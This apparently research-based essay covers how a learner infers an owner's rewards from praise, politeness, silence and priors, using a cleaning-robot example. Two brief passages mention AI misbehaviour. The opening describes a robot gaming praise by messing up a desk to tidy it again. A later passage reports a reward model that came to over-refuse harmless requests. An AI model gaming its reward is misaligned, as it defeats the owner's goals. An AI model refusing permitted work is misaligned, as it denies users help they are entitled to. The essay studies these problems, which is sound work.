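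A cleaning robot that tried to collect as many compliments as possible might mess up a desk so that it could tidy it again. It would do better to treat "good job" as evidence about what the owner wants, but it would still have to work out what the owner meant. Ho and colleagues found two main styles of teaching. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a permitted tile, even in the wrong direction.

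The robot should infer different weights depending on which of these styles the owner uses. Suppose it could achieve exactly two of its three features, and it tidied the desk quickly but didn't vacuum. If "good job" means that this was the correct choice, the owner must value both the desk and speed at least as much as vacuuming. If it means only that the run was acceptable, the owner might well have preferred vacuuming. People divide almost evenly between these styles, so the robot shouldn't assume that everyone uses the same one.

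The learner could include in each hypothesis a reading of what praise measures, as it did with the owner's generosity, and look for runs where the readings predict different praise. Repeating a run helps with this, although it reveals little about the weights. If praise measures worth, an identical run should get the same praise. If it measures advantage, the praise should fade as the run becomes usual. If it measures improvement, the praise should stop at once.

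### When the speaker is being kind

People also choose words to spare one another's feelings. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, add this motive to the Rational Speech Acts speaker. In their simplest version, leaving out a small cost for longer phrases, the speaker chooses words according to

U(u, q) = φ × ln L₀(q | u) + (1 − φ) × (average value of the level that u suggests)

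The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards making the listener feel good, regardless of how the run went. The weight φ ranges from 0 for a speaker who only wants to be kind to 1 for a speaker who only wants to inform.

Adding kindness to the earlier example has almost no effect at first. If the three levels have values of 0, 1 and 2, and φ is one half, the probability of the middle level after "good" falls from 69% to 68%. "Good" is still strictly false of the lowest level, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any concern for accuracy rules out the white lie.

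Real words have softer edges. Yoon and colleagues asked 51 people how well each word fitted each level and used graded meanings instead. Suppose, then, that "good" is 10% acceptable for a run at the lowest level, while "excellent" is 10% acceptable for the middle level and 1% for the lowest. A robot that knows how kind its owner is should now draw these conclusions from "good":

| Level of the run | Owner only informs | Owner weighs both equally | Owner is only kind |
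|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 13% | 27% | 33% |
| Middle | 57% | 44% | 33% |
| Top | 30% | 29% | 33% |

The purely kind owner chooses the same words whatever happened, so the robot learns nothing from them. On average, a word from the informative owner carries 0.35 bits about the level of the run, and a word from the owner with mixed motives carries 0.12. The robot therefore needs roughly three times as many remarks from the owner with mixed motives to learn the same amount.

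A polite owner's compliments reveal much less than a blunt owner's, but their faint praise reveals almost as much. When the owner's motives change from purely informative to mixed, the probability of the top level after "excellent" falls from 81% to 56%, while the probability of the lowest level after "fine" falls only from 60% to 54%.

The robot usually won't know φ, but it can infer φ and the level together, as the pragmatic listener in the model does. If the informative and mixed owners are equally likely at the start, "excellent" raises the probability of the mixed owner to 58% and "fine" lowers it to 43%. One remark is weak evidence of an owner's manners, but the robot would be able to estimate φ better from several dozen.

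Yoon and colleagues tested their model on 202 people, who read about someone asking a speaker for an opinion on work such as a poem. Participants learned the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and whether the speaker wanted to be accurate, kind or both. They then chose one of eight phrases, from "It was terrible" to "It wasn't amazing". When a speaker wanted to be both kind and accurate about bad work, participants favoured indirect phrases such as "It wasn't terrible".

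Accuracy and kindness alone couldn't account for that preference, so the researchers needed a third motive, the wish to appear both honest and kind, which favours phrases that are neither blunt nor flattering. The full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 92% without this motive. Even for speakers who only wanted to be kind, the fitted model put a quarter of the weight on accuracy, so their compliments still carried some information.

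This means that the cleaning robot's owner may use the "not" in "not great" to be polite, so a scoring program that gives the phrase −1 could underestimate the owner's displeasure. However, the participants chose words for an imagined speaker talking to another person. Owners may feel less need to protect a robot's feelings, in which case a φ fitted to human conversation would make the robot discount sincere praise.

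### Two tests of speaker models for reward

Lin and colleagues tested a speaker model on their booking assistant. They created a game called FlightPref, in which a user had hidden preferences over eight features of flights, such as price and carrier. The user described the best of three flights, and a partner tried to book it and to guess the user's choice from later sets. The researchers collected 2,568 utterances from 813 games. Their speaker mixes two aims:

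P(u | w, flights) = α × P_action(u | w, flights) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | w)

The action part favours words that pick out the best flight on the current list, and the reward part favours words that describe what the user likes in general. The researchers set α to one half. They measured how often each version of the listener identified the best of three flights in new sets, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

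| What the listener takes language to describe | Accuracy on new sets of flights |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 52.8% |
| Rewards only | 57.8% |
| Actions and rewards | 59.1% |

The full model is 12% better, in relative terms, than one that treats language only as a description of actions. Most of that gain comes from the reward part, and combining the two parts adds just 1.3 percentage points over the reward part alone. The researchers calculated that a listener who knew which part to trust for each remark would reach 62.9%, so the fixed half-and-half mixture wastes some of the evidence. They also tested on the 91 games in which the players had scored highest, so the language was probably clearer than usual.

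Sumers and colleagues tested whether a listener can work out how far ahead a speaker is thinking. In their mushroom experiment, 99 people advised tourists who would visit one, two or four patches, of which the adviser could see only the first. This number of patches is the speaker's horizon. For each tourist, the adviser picked from menus either an instruction to take a certain mushroom or a description of one feature. The pragmatic listener considers every horizon H along with every set of weights:

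L₁(w | u, patch) ∝ P(w) × Σ_H S₁(u | w, patch, H) × P(H)

An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking only about the patch in view, so the listener draws cautious conclusions about other patches. A description suggests that the speaker has a longer horizon in mind, so the listener can draw broader conclusions. The researchers used all 2,772 remarks to calculate the average reward each kind of listener would earn on future patches.

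| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Assumes one patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 |

The overall gain came from instructions. Compared with taking the words literally, inferring the horizon raised the average reward by 0.423 after instructions but lowered it by 0.067 after descriptions. Under the speaker model, people exaggerate a feature's worth if that would help the tourist choose well, for example by calling spots +2 when they are worth +1. In fact people almost always gave the true value, so correcting for exaggeration reduced the listener's reward.

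Neither experiment tests pure evaluation. The flight users explained what they wanted before anyone booked it, and the mushroom guides could not say "well done". The largest gain came from instructions, even though they don't mention reward. This is encouraging because "good job" is also incomplete, since it doesn't name a feature. But an instruction identifies an action that the speaker prefers to the others available. Researchers would have to run the same comparison on bare praise to find out whether pragmatic inference helps there.

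### When the speaker model is wrong

A pragmatic robot draws stronger conclusions than a literal one, so misjudging the speaker can make it overconfident. Suppose the owner picks any true word at random, but the robot assumes a sharpness of 4. When the owner says "fine", the robot will be 85% sure that the run was at the lowest level, when it should be only 55% sure. If the owner's sharpness is 4 and the robot assumes random choice, the robot will be 55% sure when it could be 85% sure. This second mistake slows the robot's learning but doesn't make it overconfident.

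Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this asymmetry is general. They call people literal if they simply pursue what they want, and pedagogic if they choose their behaviour to teach the robot. A literal robot expects a literal person, and a pedagogic robot expects a pedagogic one. When the person and the robot share the same goal, the four possible pairs always rank like this, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

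1. Pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. Pedagogic person, literal robot
3. Literal person, literal robot
4. Literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof uses only the definitions. A pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person, so swapping it for a literal robot can't improve the result. A pedagogic person adapts to a literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person would. A literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with that person.

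Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had demonstrated routes across coloured tiles, some of them while trying to teach a learner which colours were safe. The literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot even from the people who were trying to teach, although that difference could be due to chance. One reason is that people vary, and the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of those who were meant to be teaching. In simulations, this much variation lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and barely affected the literal robot's. But the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers hadn't identified.

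A more accurate model of the speaker may not solve the problem, because predicting words and inferring rewards are different tasks. Milli and Dragan demonstrate this with nine observations, which could be remarks to the cleaning robot. An owner who cares about the desk says "great" twice and "fine" once. An owner who cares about speed says "fine" twice and "not great" four times. Model A matches both owners' word frequencies exactly. Model B matches the desk owner's frequencies but swaps the speed owner's, giving "fine" a probability of 2/3 and "not great" 1/3.

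The nine remarks are four times as probable under Model A as under Model B. But if the robot starts with equal probabilities for the two owners, the probability of the speed owner after "fine" is 50% under Model A and 67% under Model B. Two of the three "fine" remarks came from the speed owner, so the correct series of owners has a probability of 12.5% under Model A and 14.8% under Model B.

The worse model wins because the starting probabilities are equal. The speed owner made six of the nine remarks, and a robot that started with a probability of 2/3 for that owner would do better with Model A, by 14.8% to 12.8%. An error in the speaker model can offset an error in the prior, so correcting only one of them may make the robot's inferences worse.

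In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) found in simulations that when the speaker cared only about the patch in view, a listener who assumed a longer horizon overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener. Inferring the speaker's horizon removed this risk.

That remedy didn't work for Milli and Dragan, who let the pedagogic robot use a better-fitting mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour and saw no improvement. Whether it works may depend on how much the evidence reveals about the person. A speaker's choice between an instruction and a description is a good clue to the horizon, but a single route across some tiles is a weaker clue to whether someone is teaching. "Good job" reveals even less about the person who says it. With a new owner, a robot would be wise to assume a low sharpness and raise it only if the owner's words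 turn out to track the quality of the runs closely.

### Language models as stand-ins for the speaker

The hand-built examples limit the owner to three words, but real owners have thousands. An engineer can instead use a language model to estimate the probability that an owner with given weights would make a particular remark. *Language and Experience* (2025) does this for advice about how a game works, using LLaMA-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024. For each candidate theory of the game, the language model estimates the probability that a player who believed the theory would write a given message. The paper concedes that these estimates don't describe human speakers accurately, but argues that the method needs only their relative sizes.

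This defence covers only some errors. If the language model halves both chances of "good job", from 90% and 30% to 45% and 15%, their ratio is unchanged, so the probability of the vacuuming-only owner still falls from 25% to 10%. But if the language model assigns a high chance to praise whatever the robot does, say 95% and 70%, that probability falls only to 20%, and the robot learns too little from each compliment.

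Recent evidence suggests that language models are often too nice when they play users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback, and models that were more capable in general weren't reliably more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing number of studies in which simulated users were too predictable, cooperative and well organised. This evidence is about what language models write when they play users, and they might do better at estimating how likely a user is to make a given remark.

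The results on politeness are more favourable. Zhao found in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* that models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduce the main effects from computational research on polite speech. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits Yoon and colleagues' model to the phrases that language models choose, and estimates how much weight each language model gives to accuracy, kindness and self-presentation. An engineer could use the same method to check whether a stand-in is kinder than the owner it represents.

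Language models can also substitute their own judgement for the speaker's. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared each user's next message in real chatbot conversations with one a language model wrote in the user's place. Real users pushed back more after the chatbot had challenged a view they held. Pushback from the study's main simulator, a GPT model, changed far less. Its objections depended mostly on whether the chatbot was wrong, and it sometimes corrected the view it was supposed to hold. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users. A model simulating the cleaning robot's owner could make the same kind of mistake by complaining about a dusty carpet when the weights in its prompt give vacuuming no value.

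Showing the GPT simulator examples of real users didn't help, but limiting its supposed knowledge in the prompt restored the effect of being challenged. Abi Nader and colleagues have the language model translate a remark into a change in the weights, without modelling why the speaker chose those words. This is simpler, but it leaves no obvious place to record that a particular owner is polite or reserved, or judges each run against the one before. An engineer who uses a language model to simulate the speaker can check its predictions against what the owner says after runs whose worth is already known.

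## Deciding what neutral or missing feedback means

A speaker model also has to cover the days when the owner doesn't judge the run. They may glance at the desk and start cooking without a word, or say "oh, you've finished" in an even tone. Such a reply is neutral feedback because it expresses neither approval nor disapproval. A learner needs a rule for neutral replies and for silence, even if the rule is to ignore them.

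Suppose the owner had said nothing after the first afternoon's run, f = (1, 1, 0). The four candidate owners say "good job" after 90% of runs worth 2 and 30% of runs worth nothing, so they leave it unsaid after 10% and 70%. Three simple rules lead the robot to very different beliefs:

| How the robot treats the silence | Vacuuming only | Each of the other three owners |
|---|---|---|
| As a "good job" | 10% | 30% |
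| As no evidence | 25% | 25% |
| As praise withheld | 70% | 10% |

The third row follows from Bayes' rule if the owner saw the run and those percentages are right. But the owner may not have looked at the desk, or may speak up only when something is wrong. Researchers have used versions of all three rules, while others score silence as zero or try to infer each person's feedback habits.

### Taking a neutral remark as approval

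The literal model from the shape-collecting game scores a remark by its tone alone, so a remark with a neutral tone scores zero. This is inaccurate when people leave out the judgement because it seems obvious. A teacher who typed "pink circles" usually meant that pink circles were good, but the model treats the zero as evidence that they are worth nothing.

Sumers and colleagues therefore built a second version, the pragmatic model, which adds two assumptions about how people talk. The first is that neutral-sounding remarks are positive, so the model scores them +15, nearly as high as clear praise. The second is that people mention what matters, so after each update the model makes another, with a score of −30, on all the features that the first update left alone. As a result, features that nobody mentions gradually lose weight.

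The pragmatic model scored an estimated 7.8 percentage points higher than the literal one across live teaching and replayed messages combined (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The gap was 8.1 points with live teachers and 7.6 on replayed messages. The researchers tested the two assumptions only as a pair, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from reading neutral remarks as praise. When they tested each form of feedback separately, the two assumptions helped most with descriptions.

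The cleaning robot example shows why they might help less with evaluations. Suppose we shrink the scores tenfold to suit the robot's scale, and the owner says "oh, you've finished" after the first run. The neutral default adds 0.67 to the weights on the desk and speed. The second update then lowers the weight on the vacuum from 0 to −2.4. If the owner had said "tidy desk", their choice to name the desk and not the vacuum would be some evidence about what they care about. But "oh, you've finished" names nothing, and the vacuum went unmentioned only because the robot hadn't used it. With a weight of −2.4 on the vacuum, the robot has little reason to use it and discover the mistake.

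Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested the same default on complete silence. They showed 26 people recordings of the video game Pac-Man and gave them one button for a correct move and another for a bad one. On average, people pressed neither button 30% of the time. A program then learned the game over 1,000 attempts, using these judgements to guide its choice of moves. It did best when it counted silence as approval, even with teachers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

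The recordings may explain part of this. The experimenters had played the games themselves, and their moves were better than random ones. Without any teacher, a program that assumed every recorded move was good did better than one that assumed every move was bad. Suppose 90% of the moves are good, and a teacher is silent after 20% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. Silence then lowers the chance that a move is good from 90% to 67%. Most moves followed by silence are still good, so a learner that must give them all the same label should label them good.

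In the same study, telling teachers that their silence would count as approval made their judgements less useful. The learner's average score fell from 462 to 447 on one board and from 413 to 371 on the other. Telling them that silence would count as criticism barely changed the scores. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may already tend to use silence to signal approval, and that instructions interfere with this habit.

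### Scoring silence as zero

Whether a score of zero is neutral depends on how the robot learns. A regression treats it as a measurement. After the first "good job" (+3), the robot estimates that the run was worth 2.67. If it repeats the run and records the owner's silence as a zero, the estimate falls to 1.41. After nine silent repeats it is 0.30, although the owner has never criticized the run. If the robot discards the silences, the estimate stays at 2.67.

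Earlier systems treated silence differently. Cobot, the chat program in LambdaMOO, in effect gave it a reward of zero, while TAMER learned only from the feedback it received. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a simple learner in each style and had volunteers train both. The learner that scored silence as zero learned the whole task in 19% of sessions, and the one that ignored silence did so in 17%, so neither rule had a clear advantage in short sessions. Scoring silence as zero should do more damage over time, as an owner stops commenting on a run that the robot now does every day.

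In other methods, a zero really does mean no evidence. A common form of reinforcement learning changes a model in proportion to

R × (direction that makes the action more likely)

where R is the reward for the action. With R = 0 nothing changes, so scoring a reply as zero is the same as throwing it away.

### Leaning negative

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, used this formula in one version of RESPECT, a method that lets a language model learn from how people react to it. They tested it with a matching game in which a person sees ten abstract shapes and describes three to five of them, usually over several turns, while the model tries to select the right ones. Instead of rating the model, people just say "no, try again" or go on to describe the next shape.

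After each round of games, RESPECT had the original version of the model reread the conversations and label each of the player's actions by the person's reaction, then retrained the player on those labels. One prompt offered only positive and negative labels and told the model to lean negative if a reply sounded neutral. The other added a neutral label. Both prompts counted moving on to the next stage, the closest thing to silence in this game, as a sign of approval.

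What a negative label does then depends on the training. The researchers tried three methods: fine-tuning the model on positive actions only, reinforcement learning with rewards of 1, 0 and −0.1, and KTO, which trains a model towards desired answers and away from undesired ones. These are the shares of games the model won after three rounds:

| Training method | What happens to a neutral label | Two labels | Three labels |
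|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on positives | Discarded | 78.7% | 74.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Scored as zero | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| KTO | Discarded | 46.9% | 66.1% |

Fine-tuning on positives ignores both neutral and negative labels, so labelling an unclear reply negative has the same effect as discarding it. The two-label version still did better than the three-label one, perhaps because it found more positives. With three labels, the model was more cautious and labelled more of the satisfied replies neutral. Chen and colleagues found that having more data was worth slightly more noise. But each version's result comes from only about 330 games, so the 4.7-point gap could be chance.

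The largest gap, for KTO, is hard to interpret because the two-label version broke down during repeated training and began issuing meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". The researchers suspect that KTO works poorly when a model is retrained many times, so the neutral replies may not explain the gap.

The researchers continued with the best version, two labels and positives only, for three more rounds. Its success rate rose from 31% at the start to 82% after six rounds. To check whether people had become better at playing with the model, the researchers brought back the original model at the end. It won 33% of its games, so nearly all of the improvement came from the training. Pairs of human players won every game.

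The labels were good enough for this, though far from perfect. More than 90% of the positive labels were right, counting cases that human annotators considered neutral as right. About 15% of all labels were false negatives. In one example, the speaker implied approval by moving on to the next shape, but the model did not label this as approval even though its prompt described that case.

Mistaking a success for a failure does little harm when a model learns only from its successes. The model loses one good example, whereas mistaking a failure for a success would teach it a specific wrong action. But the cleaning robot's regression learns from negative scores as readily as from positive ones, so if it treats "oh, you've finished" as negative, it lowers its weights on a tidy desk and a quick finish.

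### Discarding most of what a crowd says

Most messages that users send to chatbots don't evaluate the previous answer. For *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the message each user wrote after an answer in 10,000 examples from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The model labelled 82% of the messages neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In a sample that the researchers read, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and the rest were follow-up questions about it.

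These users praise so rarely that they behave more like critics, so a neutral message from them is weak evidence that the answer was good. Suppose that 70 out of every 100 answers were good, and that nobody praised a bad answer or complained about a good one. Out of every 100 answers, one drew praise and 17 drew complaints, so 69 of the 82 neutral messages would have followed a good answer. A neutral message would then raise the chance that an answer was good from 70% to 84%. But a developer who labelled every neutral message positive would have 83 positives for every 17 complaints, and 13 of those positives would be wrong.

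Peng and colleagues sorted messages into five levels of satisfaction and mostly discarded the neutral ones. They told the language model to choose the neutral level unless it had strong evidence for another. Follow-up questions that showed engagement with the answer had their own positive level.

They then searched the neutral messages for approval they had missed. The researchers relabelled a neutral message as positive if the user had given positive feedback within two turns of it and the two messages were close in meaning. They checked 20 cases by hand, and 90% supported the relabelling. The relabelling added about 12,310 positives, a 29% increase. They dropped the remaining neutral messages and trained a reward model, a program that scores answers, on the 186,000 examples left. Without the added positives, the smaller of their two reward models scored 2 percentage points lower on tests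 of chat and of mathematics.

Users often object when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request, and a reward model trained on those objections learns that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and corrected their labels too. Without this correction, the reward model's score on requests that should be refused fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

The correction also lowered the model's score on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right one, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The model seems to have learned from the 572 labels to favour refusals in general, not just justified ones. The average of the two scores still improved, from about 63% to 81%.

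A single message can also be neutral in one part and critical in another. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a system that splits each message into parts before deciding what to discard. SLIFT labels a part "Fix" if every valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, as with a factual correction. It labels a part "Spec" if it only suits this particular case, as with a request for an analogy from the kitchen. Anything ambiguous, irrelevant or unrelated to the original request is "Null", and the model doesn't learn any new behaviour from it. If the cleaning robot's owner said "you missed the desk, and has the post come?", this rule would keep the complaint and drop the question, while a rule for whole messages would have to keep or drop both.

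None of these methods can use the last answer in a conversation, because no message follows it. Some users leave because they have what they wanted and others because they have given up, but the transcripts look the same. Researchers also disagree about whether the remaining feedback is worth training on.

### Inferring the owner's habit

Many dog trainers reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish. With such a trainer, a missing treat tells the dog that it did something wrong. With a trainer who only scolds, the absence of a scolding tells it that all is well. Loftin and colleagues turn this into a model with two numbers for each trainer: μ₊, the chance of silence after an action the trainer thinks is correct, and μ₋, the chance of silence after one they think is wrong. The trainer also misjudges an action with probability ε. The chances of silence are then

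P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Silence is evidence only if these two differ. For the cleaning robot, ignore misjudgements for now and imagine two kinds of owner. A praise-giver is silent after 20% of good runs and 90% of bad ones. A critic is silent after 90% of good runs and 20% of bad ones. If the robot is 90% sure that it has a praise-giver, it expects silence after

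0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27% of good runs

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83% of bad runs

If the run was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, silence lowers the chance that it was good to 27/(27 + 83), or about 25%. The answer changes with the robot's belief about the owner:

| Belief about the owner | Chance that a silent run was good |
|---|---|
| Certainly a praise-giver | 18% |
| 90% praise-giver | 25% |
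| Even odds | 50% |
| 90% critic | 75% |
| Certainly a critic | 82% |

The robot can use this to update its estimate of the weights by computing which candidate owners would have called the run good. If it assigns 90% probability to the owner being a praise-giver, silence after the first afternoon raises the probability that the owner cares only about vacuuming from 25% to 51%.

When the owner is equally likely to be a praise-giver or a critic, silence doesn't change the odds that a run was good, but the robot should still record it because later feedback can make it informative. Suppose the owner says "good job" after a different run, which was also equally likely to be good or bad. Praise-givers say this far more often than critics do, so the probability that the owner is a praise-giver rises from 50% to 89%. The earlier silence is now evidence of a bad run, and the chance that the silent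 run was good drops from 50% to 25%.

Loftin and colleagues automated the process in an algorithm called I-SABL. It starts with every combination of μ₊ and μ₋ equally likely. It then alternates between estimating the trainer's habit from its current guess about the correct actions and updating that guess in the light of the habit. In each situation it picks the action with the highest value of

α × (praises − complaints) + β × silences

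α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. β is negative for a praise-giver, positive for a critic, and zero for someone who is equally likely to stay silent after good and bad actions. For a known praise-giver with the percentages above who misjudges 5% of actions, α is 2.94 and β is −1.30, so one silence counts a little less than half as much as one complaint.

#### How common each habit is

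In the studies by Loftin and colleagues, people trained a virtual dog to chase away rats that came from different sides of the screen. The researchers sorted each training session by whether the person responded to more than half of the dog's correct actions and whether they responded to more than half of its wrong ones.

| Habit | Volunteers | Paid online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 93 | 446 |
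| Mostly praises | 125 | 59 |
| Mostly criticises | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely responds | 3 | 10 |

The researchers had recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training communities, which probably explains why so many of them mostly praised. The paid workers trained a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, and the learner's appearance made no clear difference to their habits. Trainers who mostly criticized were rare in both groups, so in a game like this it would be a poor starting assumption that a trainer is equally likely to be a praise-giver or a critic. In chatbot logs, however, complaints outnumber praise 17 to 1, so a robot maker can't assume that a habit found in one setting will hold in another.

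#### What inferring the habit gains

In one study with volunteers, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. The two were about equally fast at getting half or three quarters of the task right. I-SABL's advantage appeared later, when it had enough explicit feedback to recognise how the trainer used silence. Most of the volunteers had trained dogs and mostly gave praise, which favoured I-SABL.

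Simulated trainers made it possible to compare different feedback habits. In a grid world, the learner had to identify which of 192 combinations of goal and obstacles the trainer had in mind. The table gives the average number of steps the learner needed.

| Trainer | Infers the habit | Ignores silence | Assumes the right habit | Assumes the opposite habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually fails |
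| Mostly criticises | 76 | 191 | 51 | Usually fails |

When the trainer responded to nearly everything, a learner that inferred the trainer's habit took 44 steps and one that ignored silence took 47, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inferring the habit therefore made little difference when silence was rare, but it more than halved the number of steps when silence was common. Assuming the wrong habit was much worse than assuming none, because a learner that expects criticism from a trainer who instead gives praise counts each silence after a mistake as approval.

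The simulated trainers followed the same formula that the algorithm uses and never changed how they gave feedback, so real trainers' feedback should be harder to interpret. The formula also treats all praise alike, so unlike the regression, it can't use the difference between "good" and "great".

### When the habit changes

People tend to say less as training goes on. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a study of people training a TAMER agent, found that feedback became more frequent early in training and then dropped sharply. MacGlashan and colleagues describe this fading of praise as a useful strategy because it saves the trainer effort and nobody has to announce that training is over.

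For the robot, this means that μ₊ rises. Suppose a praise-giver who used to be silent after 20% of good runs is now silent after 90% of them, the same rate as after bad runs. Silence no longer helps the robot tell good runs from bad ones. A robot that starts from even odds and still uses the 20% figure will conclude that a run followed by silence had only an 18% chance of being good, and it may give up the behaviour it has just mastered.

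Loftin and colleagues saw such changes within single sessions. One participant began by rewarding every correct move, later rewarded correct moves at random, and ignored mistakes throughout. Another tolerated mistakes at first because the dog was new to the task, then began to punish them. In about 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the trainer kept the same habit in both halves, but those sessions were short. The habits of someone training a household robot would have months to change, and the model has no term for change. An engineer could account for it by giving recent runs more weight in the estimates of μ₊ and μ₋.

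### Choosing a rule and noticing a wrong one

Before choosing a rule, the robot should check whether the owner saw the run. If they didn't, their silence is no evidence and the robot should discard it. If the robot can't tell, it should infer less from silence. For example, an owner who is known to give praise but sees only half of the runs will be silent after 60% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones. Silence then lowers the chance that a run was good from 50% to 39%, whereas it would lower it to 18% if the owner saw every run.

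Treating a neutral remark as positive is a reasonable default when the remark names something, such as "the desk", at least if people in that setting name what they like. It is a poor default for "oh, you've finished". A robot that gets feedback from one owner for months can learn what that owner usually means by neutral feedback. It should start with little confidence in any interpretation, because assuming the opposite of what the owner means does so much harm. A chatbot that gets three messages from each stranger can't learn each person's habits. Discarding most neutral messages makes more sense there, since the developer has plenty of other messages. Treating neutral feedback as negative is safe mainly when the training ignores negative feedback or gives it very little weight.

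The clearest way to check any of these rules is again to use a run whose worth the robot already knows, such as one that did exactly what the owner asked. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the owner is a praise-giver, and it gets silence after three such runs in a row. Each silence is 4.5 times as likely if the owner is a critic, so the robot's probability that the owner is a praise-giver should fall to 9%.

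Without such runs, the robot can compare its errors on days when the owner spoke with its errors on days when they didn't. In the earlier example, nine silences scored as zero had pulled the estimate for a run down to 0.30. If the owner then says "good job" (+3), the score is 2.7 points above the estimate. One gap of that size could be due to a good mood, but if the owner's remarks keep scoring higher than the robot predicted, its score for silence is probably too low. If its score for silence is too high, the owner will complain about runs that the robot had counted as approved. To detect either pattern, the robot has to record which scores came from the owner's words and which it filled in itself.

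A wrong label can also reduce a reward model's accuracy on one kind of case without affecting the rest. Peng and colleagues' reward model scored 80.0% on ordinary chat without the 572 corrected complaints and 79.3% with them, so a developer who tested only on chat would have seen no reason to make the correction.

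## Choosing the prior that decides when the words do not

If an owner says "good job" after every run, the remark has the same probability, c, under every set of weights, and Bayes' rule gives

P(w | remark) = c × P(w) / c = P(w)

The posterior equals the prior, but the robot still has to choose a run tomorrow. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove that acting on the mean of the posterior gives the highest expected reward, and here that is the mean of the prior. If one manufacturer sets the average weights to (1, 0, 0) and another sets them to (0, 1, 0), the first robot will tidy a buried desk slowly and the second will finish quickly and leave it buried. Neither robot's choice will change, however many compliments this owner gives. If the prior is centred on zero, every run has an expected reward of zero, and the choice depends on how the robot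 breaks ties.

Most owners' remarks settle some combinations of weights and leave others open. Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, describes what happens then, crediting earlier work by Poirier, Gustafson, and Moon and Schorfheide. With plenty of data, the posterior splits into two parts:

P(settled, open | data) = P(settled | data) × P(open | settled)

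The second factor comes from the prior alone. For the robot, the owner's feedback settles two sums, desk plus speed and desk plus vacuum, but not how each sum divides. This partial ignorance is harder to notice than complete ignorance, because all three estimates change when the owner speaks.

### The same remarks under another prior

Suppose an engineer thinks few owners have strong views about vacuuming, and lowers the prior variance of the vacuum weight from 4 to 0.25. The other settings stay the same, and so do the two remarks, "good job" (+3) for the quick, tidy run and "not great" (−1) for the slow run with the vacuum.

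The first remark has the same effect as before. The second is again a surprise of −2.33 points, but the robot now divides it differently.

| | Desk | Speed | Vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change per point of surprise, original prior | 0.31 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| Change per point of surprise, new prior | 0.64 | −0.51 | 0.07 |
| Final weight, original prior | 0.62 | 1.91 | −1.29 |
| Final weight, new prior | −0.16 | 2.53 | −0.17 |

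The sign of the weight on tidying has flipped, although the owner's words haven't changed. The new prior keeps the weight on vacuuming close to zero, so the robot has to attribute "not great" to tidying the desk and then "good job" to speed. The engineer meant to express a view about vacuuming, but the prior also changed what the robot infers about tidying desks.

A robot with the original prior would tidy the desk whenever it could do so without losing time. With the new prior, it would leave the desk alone even then, though it would still give a 43% chance that the owner likes a tidy desk, compared with 69% under the original prior. More remarks on the same two runs would make matters worse. If the owner kept giving the same scores, the desk weight would settle at 0.67 under the original prior and at −0.72 under the new one, and the robot with the new prior would become 94% sure that its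 owner dislikes a tidy desk.

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood*, describe the same effect in more complex models. When the data determine only a combination of quantities, the prior keeps affecting the answer no matter how much data arrives, and a prior on one quantity changes the estimate of another. They recommend choosing a prior with the measurements in mind. For the robot, that means working out what the prior implies for the combinations that the remarks don't determine.

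### Where a prior can come from

The table shows the weights that the same two remarks produce under five priors. Unless noted, each weight has prior mean 0 and prior variance 4.

| Prior | Desk | Speed | Vacuum | Desk + speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and symmetric | 0.62 | 1.91 | −1.29 | 2.52 |
| Vacuum variance 0.25 | −0.16 | 2.53 | −0.17 | 2.37 |
| Sparse: each weight has an even chance of being zero | 0.23 | 2.03 | −0.59 | 2.26 |
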